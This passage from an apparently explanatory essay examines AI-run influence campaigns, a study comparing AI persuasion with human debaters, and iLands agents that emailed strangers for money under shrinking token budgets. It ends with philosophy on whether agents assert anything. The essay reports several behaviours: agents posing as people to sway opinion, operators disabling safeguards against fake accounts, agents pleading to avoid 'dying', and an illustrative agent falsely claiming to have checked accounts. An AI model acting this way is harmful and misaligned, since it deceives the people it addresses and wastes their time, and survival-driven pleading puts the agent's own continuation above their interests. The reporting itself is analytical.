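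Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". In the post that Sharwood quotes in The Register, she rejected the idea that deceiving an online community without consent could be low risk. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told The Washington Post (2025) that he felt violated. He had been reluctant to join Reddit but did so partly because its first rule is "Remember the human", and he had found that people in r/changemyview stayed civil.

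The best defence of the experiment is that hostile groups can do the same thing in secret, so the public should know how well it works. But the affected members had not agreed to it, and they can no longer be sure which of their past arguments were with people. Later researchers also showed that they could measure AI persuasion on volunteers who knew they were in a study.

### Iran, China and two Israeli operations

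In September 2026 The New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used agents to run influence campaigns, in which someone uses a set of accounts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them, almost from start to finish. According to *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), the operators downloaded Chinese models that anyone can modify and, in most cases, turned off the safeguards against creating fake accounts. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events.

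The reporters' sources, security researchers and US officials who spoke anonymously, described the campaigns as crude. They traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups and the two Israeli ones to private companies.

#### The Iranian accounts

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in big cities. They posted memes critical of the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians, and nearly 80,000 people followed them. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published three weeks before the Times story, almost certainly describes the same network. Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts whose supposed owners were activists, students and graphic designers in places like San Diego and Atlanta. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram profiles.

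Meta described a much smaller role for the agents. It referred throughout to human operators, who hid their location behind American and Canadian internet addresses, and said only that AI generated some of the content. The word "operators" is weak evidence by itself, because Meta uses it for every network. But Meta explicitly described automated accounts in an Israeli case in the same report and did not do so here.

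Both accounts could be true. Meta sees what happens on its own sites, while US intelligence may have learned about the software on the Iranian side. There is good evidence that accounts posing as Americans posted AI-made memes, but until somebody publishes logs or code, the evidence that agents decided to post them will remain much weaker.

ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), which carries a long version of the Times report, quotes Meta as saying that automated systems can now produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". The quotation leaves out the next words in Meta's sentence, "per unit of output", which makes the automation sound more complete than Meta claimed. A person who writes one instruction and gets 10,000 comments has intervened very little per comment, but has still decided the purpose of all of them.

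#### The Chinese campaign

There is less public evidence about the Chinese campaign. The officials attributed it to state-backed actors, but none of the case studies in Meta's report covers a Chinese network.

In a better-documented Chinese operation, by contrast, people ran the campaign themselves and used ChatGPT to produce material for it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, whose users asked for comments and images to post on social media. One group blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and told the model to leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping.

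#### IntelEye

Former employees of NSO Group, a spyware maker blacklisted by the United States, founded the Tel Aviv company IntelEye in 2023. Its agents joined online arguments about Israel's October 2026 election. Some accounts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

Maor Sellek, a co-founder, confirmed much of this. According to Ynet, he told the Times that IntelEye had bought about 10,000 social media accounts and that agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had operated about 1,000 of them. He also said that the model had chosen the topics and the texts. A US official had said that the agents created thousands of accounts, but if Sellek is right, the company bought them instead.

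Sellek denied that this was an influence campaign. In The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots*, he called it "defensive research and testing" to learn how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models and how to detect them. A Meta spokesman said it looked like a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms, and that Meta's automatic systems had removed most of them.

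The company's defence has some support. Nobody has named a client, and a political party would be unlikely to buy accounts that argue for both sides. But someone might also post on both sides to make an argument angrier or to show a future client what the system could do. Platforms do most of the detecting, so research meant to improve detection would normally involve them. Sellek conceded that the company should have told the platforms.

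His claim about the topics is plausible. An agent that reads Israeli feeds in the months before an election will have many election posts in its context window, and it could start arguing about Netanyahu without being told to. But the company had put it in those feeds at that time.

#### Comments for hire

The second Israeli campaign in the Times story appears to be one that Meta also describes. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and judged that the people behind them were probably working for several clients. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram profiles. The operators called their method "Mother-Child". They built a few convincing brands, such as local news outlets or religious organisations, and ran automated accounts that used a commercial AI service to write relevant comments under the brands' posts.

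The brands criticised candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and spread anti-Muslim messages in Britain and Australia. Here the people chose the targets and the message, and the model wrote comments that made the brands look popular.

### What the people decided and what the model decided

| | Zurich experiment | Iranian network | IntelEye, by its own account |
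|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The researchers | The Iranian operators | The company, though the model picked the topics |
| Who chose the words? | The model, subject to review | A model, for at least some posts | The model |
| Who approved publication? | The researchers, comment by comment | Disputed: US officials describe agents working with minimal human involvement, Meta describes human operators | Nobody |
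| Who held the accounts? | The researchers | The operators | The company, which had bought them |
| Who could stop it? | The researchers and Reddit | The operators and the platforms | The company and the platforms |

The agents in earlier cases also pursued goals that people gave them, but readers could tell they were dealing with an agent, even when its operator stayed anonymous. The accounts that posed as people hid both the agent and the operator, so a reader who argued with an IntelEye account could not discount its opinion as a program's or ask who had paid for it.

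The model selects the means, such as which post to answer, what to argue and sometimes which life story to invent. Campaigns used to need people to make these choices, so staff costs limited their size. An agent removes much of that cost, whether or not anyone would call it autonomous.

As with Truth Terminal, using an open model also means that its maker can't stop the campaign, a point Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made to the Times.

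### Limited reach

Follower count is the most quoted measure of the Iranian network, but not a very good one. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta described the network's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited". The operators messaged prominent political figures and news outlets to propose making content together, but none agreed. Axios still considered the follower count notable because most state-backed campaigns attract hardly any followers.

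Earlier campaigns show that follower and like counts can be misleading. One account in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI Vague Focus* had 17,000 followers, but it dated from 2014, when it had another name, and had been silent for most of the time since. OpenAI thinks it was probably a stolen account that kept its old audience. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI Sneer Review*, two TikTok videos received 25,000 likes, but the network had written many of the comments on its own posts.

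An Iranian operation in which people did the publishing arguably got further. Its operators used ChatGPT to revise articles and write pitches to editors under the names of seven invented Western journalists. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). None of the outlets appears to have been a major news organisation. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* adds that OpenAI could not connect the operation to the Iranian government and thought it looked like work for hire.

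OpenAI could read those operators' requests because they used its service, and it banned their accounts. A campaign that uses an open model leaves no such record. Meta says it still finds AI-run networks, whichever model they use, through behaviour such as shared connections and coordinated timing. That is encouraging, although Meta can only count the networks it has caught.

### Testing AI against skilled persuaders

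Reach measures how many people saw a message, not whether it changed their minds. The most thorough test of whether messages change minds is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

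In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a partner who tried to persuade them, then rated the proposal again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants knew they were in a study but not whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

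| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Average shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 points |
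| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, with a tool for practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI models | n/a | A prompt to argue with information | About 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves. No individual in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

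The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Across the groups of people and models, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very closely. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. These links are correlations, and the experiment can't show whether length, speed or the number of claims mattered most, because the restriction changed all three together.

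In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and among those who answered, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

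### From a paid conversation to a feed

Claude Opus 4.6's fundraising results varied greatly with the setting. In the experiment, it increased donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. A few weeks earlier, it was one of several agents that together raised only $510 in the AI Village's second fundraiser. The Village agents had to find willing listeners and ask them for their own money, whereas the researchers supplied both the listeners and the £1 bonus. A test with a £1 bonus may also miss much of what these canvassers do well, since their firm had raised an average of about £36 from each of its Save the Children donors.

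Social media feeds lack the conditions that helped the AI most, since few people read a 294-word reply from a stranger and fewer still stay in a conversation for 14 minutes. A bot that writes comments of ordinary length resembles the restricted AI, which had no advantage over good debaters. Good debaters are still a high standard, and an operator could run a thousand such accounts at once. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that a message's reach tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness, so an unremarkable meme that many people see can matter more than an excellent argument in an unread reply.

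The Zurich experiment falls between the two settings. Nobody paid the members of r/changemyview to read the bots' comments, but they had come to hear arguments against their own opinions. The Iranian accounts, by contrast, posted political jokes to followers, many of whom probably agreed already.

Disclosing that the accounts were bots might not have made them much less persuasive either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

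A fake account that befriended someone and talked to them every week would come closer to the experiments' conditions than one that posts memes, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects of many such conversations add up. For now, the nearest everyday equivalent to those experiments is probably the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people consult each week. Their users choose to start the conversation, read long answers and know that they are talking to an AI.

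## iLands agents that ask strangers for money and work, 2026

In August and September 2026, journalists and academics received a wave of emails from senders that said they were AI agents, unlike the accounts in the Iranian and Israeli campaigns, which passed as ordinary people. The agents asked for work or money. Most of the emails came from iLands, an app on which anyone can create an agent without knowing how to program.

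### A balance that falls with every action

PawLogic, a start-up founded by Kaixin Tang, opened iLands to the public on 27 July 2026 after a three-week trial. A user describes a character or picks its traits from a list, and the app gives it a memory, an email address and a balance of tokens. These tokens are the app's internal unit of account, unrelated to crypto coins or to the word fragments that models process. About 1,000 tokens pay for a dollar's worth of computing.

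Thinking, replying and using tools all reduce an agent's token balance. When the balance reaches zero, the agent goes dormant but keeps its history and possessions, according to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026). The company calls this Deep Rest. The owner can end it by adding at least 3,000 tokens, or about $3.

Agents can earn tokens by selling pictures, songs or research to users and to each other. A sale between two agents only moves existing tokens between them, so new money has to come from owners, outsiders or the company. Newmoney's *Όταν η AI γίνεται επιχειρηματίας* and Inc. Russia report that Tang told Nature people had bought about 80% of the tokens.

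According to a post by Tang that Smith (2026), a freelance journalist, shared on 10 September, new agents started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spent about 230 a day on average. At that rate, a 5,000-token grant, worth five dollars, lasts about 22 days.

A busy agent runs out of tokens much sooner. Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* ("How to kill an AI agent in less than two weeks", 2026) describes a Croatian reporter's test. Her agent, Lelo, started on 1 October with 5,000 tokens and offered personalised jokes and caricatures. In 11 days it earned 1,050 tokens, spent all 6,050 over 178 transactions and went dormant. It spent an average of 550 tokens a day, or about 34 (3.4 cents) per transaction, so its income kept it going for about two more days.

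iLands gives no spending figure for an idle agent, so the first row below rests on an assumption, that the agent wakes twice a day and spends 34 tokens each time.

| Spending per day | 3,000-token grant | 5,000-token grant | 10,000-token grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 tokens (idle, assumed) | 44 days | 74 days | 147 days |
| 230 tokens (average in Tang's post) | 13 days | 22 days | 43 days |
| 550 tokens (Lelo) | 5 days | 9 days | 18 days |

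Tang also wrote that iLands had over 27,000 agents, with only 173 in Deep Rest. Since iLands had been open for at most six and a half weeks, many of the others were probably too new to have run out. Owners' purchases must have kept some of the rest going.

The budget also put pressure on owners. Users could share a sign-up code to help keep their agents active, and the Lider reporter urged colleagues, friends and her brother to use hers, with little success.

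### Who received the emails

On 12 August, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked on X whether other people were getting emails from AI agents that claimed they might die soon without help (KALW, *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story*, 2026). The agent that wrote to him had asked him to pay for its continued existence (Tom's Guide, *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own*).

Newsrooms got many more requests, including over a dozen that Tangermann counted at Futurism in six weeks. An agent called Yun wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform and that its listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. One outlet had bounced its pitch, and it had skipped another that refused AI-written work. Yun's profile picture seemed to show a child of about twelve or younger, which made the request more uncomfortable to read.

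Smith wrote in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that he received more than a dozen messages in three days, most asking for around $25. The first corrected a joke on his website's error page. He was particularly annoyed that the agents were offering to do the research he does for a living.

Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) lists other offers, including fact-checking for $20 and descriptions of footage from unsecured surveillance cameras. One agent complained that a stranger had cold-emailed it with "tighter deadlines and worse manners". TecnoAndroid reports that administrators of servers on Mastodon, a social network run largely by volunteers, also received messages.

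Jeff Sebo, a New York University philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, noticed the first emails on 9 September. He told Koebler he had received about 40 in a week, and later told Nature that it was more than 50. Nearly all began by mentioning his research. Some only asked questions, but most requested a donation or offered paid work. He didn't reply, partly because there were so many and partly because he was unsure how to treat them.

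Nature's report of 25 September, as relayed by Mint (2026), described a more delicate request. An agent asked Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, for data on research papers that might be fraudulent. It said that it was an AI and promised not to share the data. Barnett declined because he could not tell where the data would end up. His caution was sensible, since even if the agent kept its promise, anything he sent would have passed through PawLogic's software and the model provider's servers.

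A few agents did get paid. On 9 September an agent named Pip wrote to Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, that it was 12 days old and looking for "small paid jobs, not help". It estimated it had about two and a half months left, close to the idle agent's 74 days in the table. Shevlin posted the email on X. According to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, one reader then gave Pip $20 of work, and another paid $50 for a description of what being an agent was like. If all $70 went into its balance, Pip could run for about ten months at the average rate.

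Novelty probably explains those two payments, as it did much of the response to the AI Village's first charity appeal. Payments from strangers could not fund the whole platform. If 81,000 agents each used 230 tokens a day, their computing would cost about $18,600 daily, as much as 930 jobs at $20 each would bring in. Tang says the company covers much of the cost.

### The company's answer, and the weeks since

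Tang apologised to Sebo on X and wrote, "Our review found no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails." He added that the burden on recipients was "just as real". iLands introduced an unsubscribe option, which Koebler confirmed covers either one email or all of the platform's emails. Tang said the company was still reviewing rate limits.

His statement is plausible, although it rests on the company's own review. Someone directing the emails centrally is unlikely to have sent one philosopher 50 overlapping requests, and the agents had other ways to get the idea. Lelo, for example, learned from another agent that it could advertise outside the app. But PawLogic may still have caused the emails without instructing agents to send them, because it gave every agent an email address, a shrinking balance and the freedom to use email to replenish that balance.

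The unsubscribe option did not stop the practice. The Lider reporter had a second agent, Kaja, which she created about two weeks before Lelo, and so after Tang's apology. Kaja emailed two Slovenian companies on its own initiative, offering to design video surveillance notices that met the country's data protection law. Neither company replied to Kaja or to the reporter's later apology.

PawLogic has meanwhile presented some of the emails as successes. The iLands home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, features Pip, whose "one careful email" led to a paid commission, and Zack Addy, the agent that wrote to Ord. On the same page, PawLogic praises a songwriting agent for choosing an open shopfront over "cold outreach" and mentions a "First Paycheck program" that tracks what agents earn outside the app. An agent or owner reading the page could reasonably conclude that writing to strangers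 works.

The number of active agents seems to have stopped growing. Mint put it at more than 81,000 on 25 September and Lider at over 90,000 in October, but the company's counter showed 77,508 on 23 October. That count covers agents in "normal or low power mode". If the company counted the same way in September, agents were running out or leaving faster than users created new ones. Activity on X grew, meanwhile. In August iLands said more than 700 agents had accounts there, and 5,210 had posted, interacted or updated a profile by 23 October.

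### Whether the agents want to survive

Tang describes tokens as "basically metabolism", and many of the emails mention dying or staying alive. Carl Brown, a software engineer, gave KALW part of a simple explanation for this. An agent's loop continues until its tokens run out. If the context window includes a falling balance and a rule about what happens at zero, getting more tokens is an obvious next step, and email is one of the available commands. The model was also trained on a great deal of writing by people short of money, so it can imitate their tone. Some readers took the emails as a sign that the agents want to survive, but this explanation is simpler.

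Yun gave much the same explanation in its email, writing that its budget made "looking for work a survival mechanic for me", as a player might describe a video game's rules. Chatbots' descriptions of themselves are poor evidence, as Liv's were, but PawLogic's own documents confirm Yun's.

Comparing iLands agents with agents elsewhere helps to separate the effects of the budget from those of the model. ColonistOne, an agent running on a Claude Opus model, sent 2,150 emails to journalists and academics between June and September, according to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*. It asked them whether results it thought it had found were new. Its operator, Jack Parnell, had asked it to market his social network for agents. He pays $80 to $100 a month to run it, over ten times what the average iLands agent uses, and did not ask it to earn the money.

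| | iLands agents | ColonistOne |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The owner, through the character's description, and PawLogic, through the budget | Parnell, though the agent chose to write to academics |
| Who chose the words? | The model | The model |
| Who approved publication? | Nobody, by the company's account | Nobody |
| Who held the account and the money? | PawLogic ran the email and token systems; owners could add tokens | Parnell |
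| Who could stop it? | PawLogic | Parnell, or Anthropic by cutting off the model |

An operator can also assign a budget goal directly. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an email from an agent that had $4.75 in a crypto wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. That goal was clearly assigned. The target on iLands is vaguer and has no deadline, which makes it easier to mistake for the agent's own.

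An agent's behaviour depends on its personality as well as its budget. Lelo and Kaja both ran out of tokens, but Lelo joked about it, while Kaja sent its owner messages such as "I'm not asking for anything, just counting", though the two may also have used different models. PawLogic describes another agent that spent most of its earnings on studying and drawing architecture, made almost nothing from it and went dormant. A strong built-in drive to survive should have prevented that. It would also have favoured doing very little, since every unsuccessful email brings an agent closer to running out of tokens.

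Some facts fit the survival reading better. Lelo chose a cheap DeepSeek model, and Lider says that agents on the platform often choose cheap models to last longer. During the trial, one group of agents pooled tokens to rescue others and recorded IOUs when the company limited transfers. The budget rule can explain both behaviors, but they show that the rule affects more than the wording of a few emails.

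The talk of death is less accurate. Dormant agents keep their memory and can resume for about $3, so an accurate message would describe a pause until somebody pays. Pip's email was close to that. The drama in the more desperate emails probably came from the persona or from training.

KALW's reporter tentatively concluded that faulty code had made many agents believe they were running out of tokens, and that this had set off the surge in September. If so, a false token count produced the same pleas as a real shortage. But she didn't say how she reached this conclusion, and Tang's apology to Sebo doesn't mention a fault. The agent that wrote to her newsroom had pitched a story without mentioning tokens.

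PawLogic could settle much of the question by telling half of its new agents that their owners will pay every bill, changing nothing else, and counting the requests for money from each half. If requests almost disappeared among the agents told this, the budget would be the main cause. An agent might still "want" tokens in the sense of having a stored goal that guides its planning, but only because of a rule that PawLogic could quickly change.

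Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who received an offer of a $20 portrait, worries that the pursuit of tokens could lead agents to act against human values. An agent can do that by following a budget rule, without any fear of death. PawLogic also plans to train future models on what its agents do and whether anyone pays them. If pleading emails earn more, that training could teach the model to plead, and it would keep doing so after the company removed the budget.

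### What an email costs each side

Lelo's average transaction cost 3.4 cents. That average includes drawing pictures, so a short email probably costs less, possibly a fraction of a cent. The agent's budget does not include the time the recipient spends on the email.

If a recipient needs two minutes to read an email and decide what to do, and their time is worth $30 an hour, the email uses $1 of their time. That is about 29 times what the agent spends if the email costs it the full 3.4 cents. At these rates, Sebo's 50 emails would have cost the agents $1.70 in total and taken him an hour and 40 minutes.

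Under these assumptions, an agent selling a $20 service breaks even if one email in 588 leads to a sale. The other 587 recipients together lose nearly 20 hours, worth $587. If an email costs half a cent, the agent breaks even at one sale per 4,000 emails, and the lost time rises to 133 hours.

Honest labelling reduces the time recipients waste. Many of the emails to Futurism had subject lines identifying the sender as an AI agent, and a reader can delete such a message in about five seconds. Even at that speed, 587 recipients lose about 49 minutes in total, which is worth more than the $20 sale.

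Better emails can take the reader more effort to evaluate. According to DB Pro, a database company, an agent found its founder through a comment on Hacker News, read his website and sent him a fair summary of his competitors. He had to read the summary before he could decide whether it was useful. Barnett had to consider who might misuse his data, and he told Nature that agents may produce far more proposals than people can assess.

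Limits on each agent would not have protected Sebo, because 50 agents can each send him a single email. They probably all chose him because he is an obvious person to ask about an AI's welfare. To protect him, PawLogic would have to count messages by recipient across all its agents. Tang listed this as "cross-agent deduplication" among the measures under review. The unsubscribe link helps only after the first email arrives, and only with iLands, so it would not have stopped ColonistOne.

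PawLogic already sets the price of everything else its agents do, so it could also charge them for emailing strangers. At 1,000 tokens per unsolicited email, an agent with a 5,000-token grant could send five before going dormant, and would need about one sale per 20 emails to break even.

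## Whether an AI agent can assert anything, and who stands behind its words

The emails from iLands agents contained many factual claims, such as how old the agent was or how few orders it had received. If a person makes a false claim like these, the recipient can accuse them of a mistake or a lie. Philosophers disagree about whether the recipient of an agent's email can accuse anyone in the same way.

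The dispute is about assertion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) defines as the act of claiming that something is the case. Saying a declarative sentence isn't enough to assert it. An actor who says on stage that he knew Yorick isn't claiming to have known him, and someone who reads out a fact to test a microphone isn't claiming that it's true. People who assert something can usually expect others to hold them to it.

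Suppose a man wants people to give more to small charities. He sets up an agent on a social network, tells it in the persona file to encourage giving, and lets it post without his approval. A stranger asks whether a charity that runs village libraries is trustworthy, and the agent posts, "I have checked this charity's accounts and they are sound." A reader trusts the post and gives $50. The agent's log shows that it loaded the charity's home page, which mentions an annual audit, but never opened the accounts. The AI Village's agents invented endorsements in much the same way.

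The post contains one claim about the charity and another about what the agent did. Suppose also that the charity's accounts happen to be in order, so only the claim that the agent checked them is false.

### The post under three theories of assertion

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that one rule defines assertion: assert only what you know. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) describes this as a leading version of the view that assertion has a constitutive rule, a rule that makes the act what it is, as the rules of chess do for chess. People can break the rule and still assert, as liars do. The rule explains why it sounds wrong to say "The accounts are sound, but I don't know whether they are", since the speaker admits in the second half to breaking the rule in the first.

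By this standard, the post is at best a bad assertion, because its claim about the accounts is true only by luck and so isn't knowledge. The agent could properly have posted that the home page mentions an audit. But the post counts as an assertion only if the rule applies to the agent at all. It doesn't apply to a parrot, for example, which breaks no rule by squawking a false sentence.

Language models seem to have learned something like this rule. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examined what models predicted a speaker would say in 12 situations, and compared the results with several theoretical speakers, including one who may say anything true. Most models' predictions came closest to a speaker who may assert only what she believes. They generally ruled out sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it", even when these were true. So models can represent a rule for other speakers,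 but this doesn't show that they follow it in their own posts, or that anyone could blame them for breaking it.

On Robert Brandom's account, to assert something is to take on a commitment, and people create commitments by treating each other as committed, according to a passage quoted in a lecture by Schlangen (2025). The speaker must give reasons if asked, and listeners may repeat the claim and refer challengers back to the speaker. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, contrasts this with a view he associates with C. S. Peirce, on which asserting makes the speaker liable if the claim proves false. He finds Brandom's kind of account easier to defend.

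Brandom's theory seems to allow that agents can assert things, because readers treat them as committed to what they say. If a reader asks which year's accounts the agent checked, it will answer, and it may well apologise and retract its claim if the reader keeps asking. But if a donor repeats the claim to a friend and refers her to the agent for reasons, the agent has none to give. Schlangen adds that breaking a commitment must have consequences, and it is hard to find any for the agent.

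Paul Grice's theory requires a speaker to have three intentions, which Williams and Bayne (2024) list in *Chatting with Bots*. The speaker must intend the hearer to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to believe the thing partly because of that recognition. A man who secretly plants a handkerchief at a crime scene wants the police to suspect its owner, but he doesn't tell them anything, since his plan works only if they don't notice his intention.

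An agent's log may contain something like the first intention, such as the charity agent's plan to reassure the stranger. It would be much more surprising to find a plan for the stranger to believe the claim *because* she recognised that the agent wanted her to. Many human speakers never put such a thought into words either, so its absence from a log is only weak evidence that the agent lacks the intention.

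In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili concludes from such differences that machine output satisfies some theories of assertion better than others, which is why people feel both that models assert things and that they don't. This is a sensible description of the disagreement, but it doesn't settle whether the donor has anyone to complain to.

### Arguments that the agent asserts nothing

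Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the post has no literal meaning, so it cannot claim that the accounts are sound.

The obvious objection is that the donor understood the charity post. Herman Cappelen gives the example of someone who finds marks on the ground that spell out a request for money, uses them to ask for a quarter, and later learns that spilled ink made them. It would be absurd to tell him that he never asked for a quarter. Defenders of the argument can reply that a person used the marks to ask. The example shows that marks can carry a meaning nobody originally gave them, but it has a human speaker, and it is unclear whether the charity post has one.

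Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, think an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and if the people it deals with can sanction it. They argue that a model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, and that a model developers have further trained for correctness may meet the first but still fails the second.

According to Williams and Bayne, this requirement means that listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say that the criticism punished it. They suggest that a system would probably have to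 be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, before losing credibility could harm it.

Agents with budgets test Butlin and Viebahn's argument better than chatbots do. If readers stop trusting an iLands agent, it sells nothing and eventually goes dormant. On their account, this is a penalty only if going dormant is bad for the agent, and having a budget is not enough to establish that it is. A thermometer could also switch itself off after enough bad reports, but that would not turn its earlier readings into assertions.

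Another objection is that some people also have little to lose. Somebody posting from a throwaway account can still lie, even if nobody will ever identify her. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that their requirement concerns what kind of thing the speaker is. Other people could sanction the anonymous poster if they found her, but they could not sanction the charity agent even if they found it.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of conversation. His argument runs as follows:

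1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act on it.
2. Present-day language models cannot have this respect.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that successful human assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
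6. So present-day models cannot assert.

A liar does not refute this argument, because a liar has the ability and abuses it. The argument depends mostly on its second step. Almotahari reasons that when two people cooperate in a conversation, each owes the other respect. You owe a friend an explanation if you walk away while she is in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. If the chatbot had shown you respect, you would owe it some in return, so it cannot have shown you any.

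This inference depends on people's sense of what they owe to machines, which could be mistaken. Jeff Sebo, for example, was unsure how to treat the agents that wrote to him. Almotahari replies that people who feel they should be polite to chatbots resemble gamers who dislike hurting a virtual dog, whose feelings come from the game and not from a belief that the dog is real. That may explain why people feel they should be polite, but it can't establish that they owe chatbots nothing.

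He also argues, more directly, that models learn to produce plausible text whether or not it is true. This argument applies well to the charity post but less well to models that developers have trained for correctness, so Butlin and Viebahn base their case on sanctions instead.

Almotahari suggests that people may learn from a model the way they learn the time from a reliable clock, which indicates the hour without telling anyone anything. The donor could not learn even in this way, because the agent's posts about accounts did not depend on the accounts themselves.

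### Machine assertion, make-believe and cases in between

In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Boaz Miller and Ori Freiman (2018) call what machines produce "quasi-testimony", to avoid having to treat it as either full assertion or no assertion at all. They ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer plays the same words over the same loudspeaker. The announcement has the same function in both cases, and passengers learn the gate number in the same way.

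They also list four ways machine assertion differs from human assertion: it is not playful, it follows a script and is limited to one context, it goes wrong in different ways, and its source lacks moral worth. Newer models have weakened the first two differences, as Truth Terminal's jokes and the Village agents' changing projects show. The difference in moral worth remains, and it matters most here because it affects whether anyone can blame the machine.

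Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, object that if the computer's announcement is an assertion, there is no need for a special word for it. They also think the argument assumes that a speech act is nothing more than its function, and people who doubt that machines have intentions would reject that assumption. Another problem with the example is that an airport stands behind both announcements, so the passengers may be trusting the airport rather than the computer. Without the airport, the announcement looks more like the charity post.

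In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) accepts that chatbots' words are literally meaningless but denies that their users are confused. He compares talking to a chatbot to a game of make-believe, in which the text on the screen is a prop and the chatbot is a character. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. Weizenbaum called such reactions delusional, but Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries at a play.

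People can also learn facts from make-believe. Someone who imagines Italy as a boot can learn where the town of Crotone is, because the game depends on the country's real shape. Mallory thinks calculators work in a similar way. Users treat the marks on the display as answers, and the answers are useful because the machine reliably produces the right marks.

On this view, the charity post is true only in a story where a careful assistant went through the books. The donor may take part in the story, but she should not believe the post outside it, because nothing about how the agent produced the post made it likely to be true.

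Mallory's theory treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, but he concedes that a person arguing with a bot on Twitter would be right to deny that she was engaging in make-believe. He says that people who believe they are talking to a person are mistaken, and that his theory describes only the usual case. This is a fair limit for a theory of chatbots, but it leaves out much of what agents do on social networks, including the accounts that posed as Americans. The theory also fits poorly when an account is labeled as an agent. Scott Shambaugh knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent, and he still had good reason to take its accusations seriously because other people could believe them.

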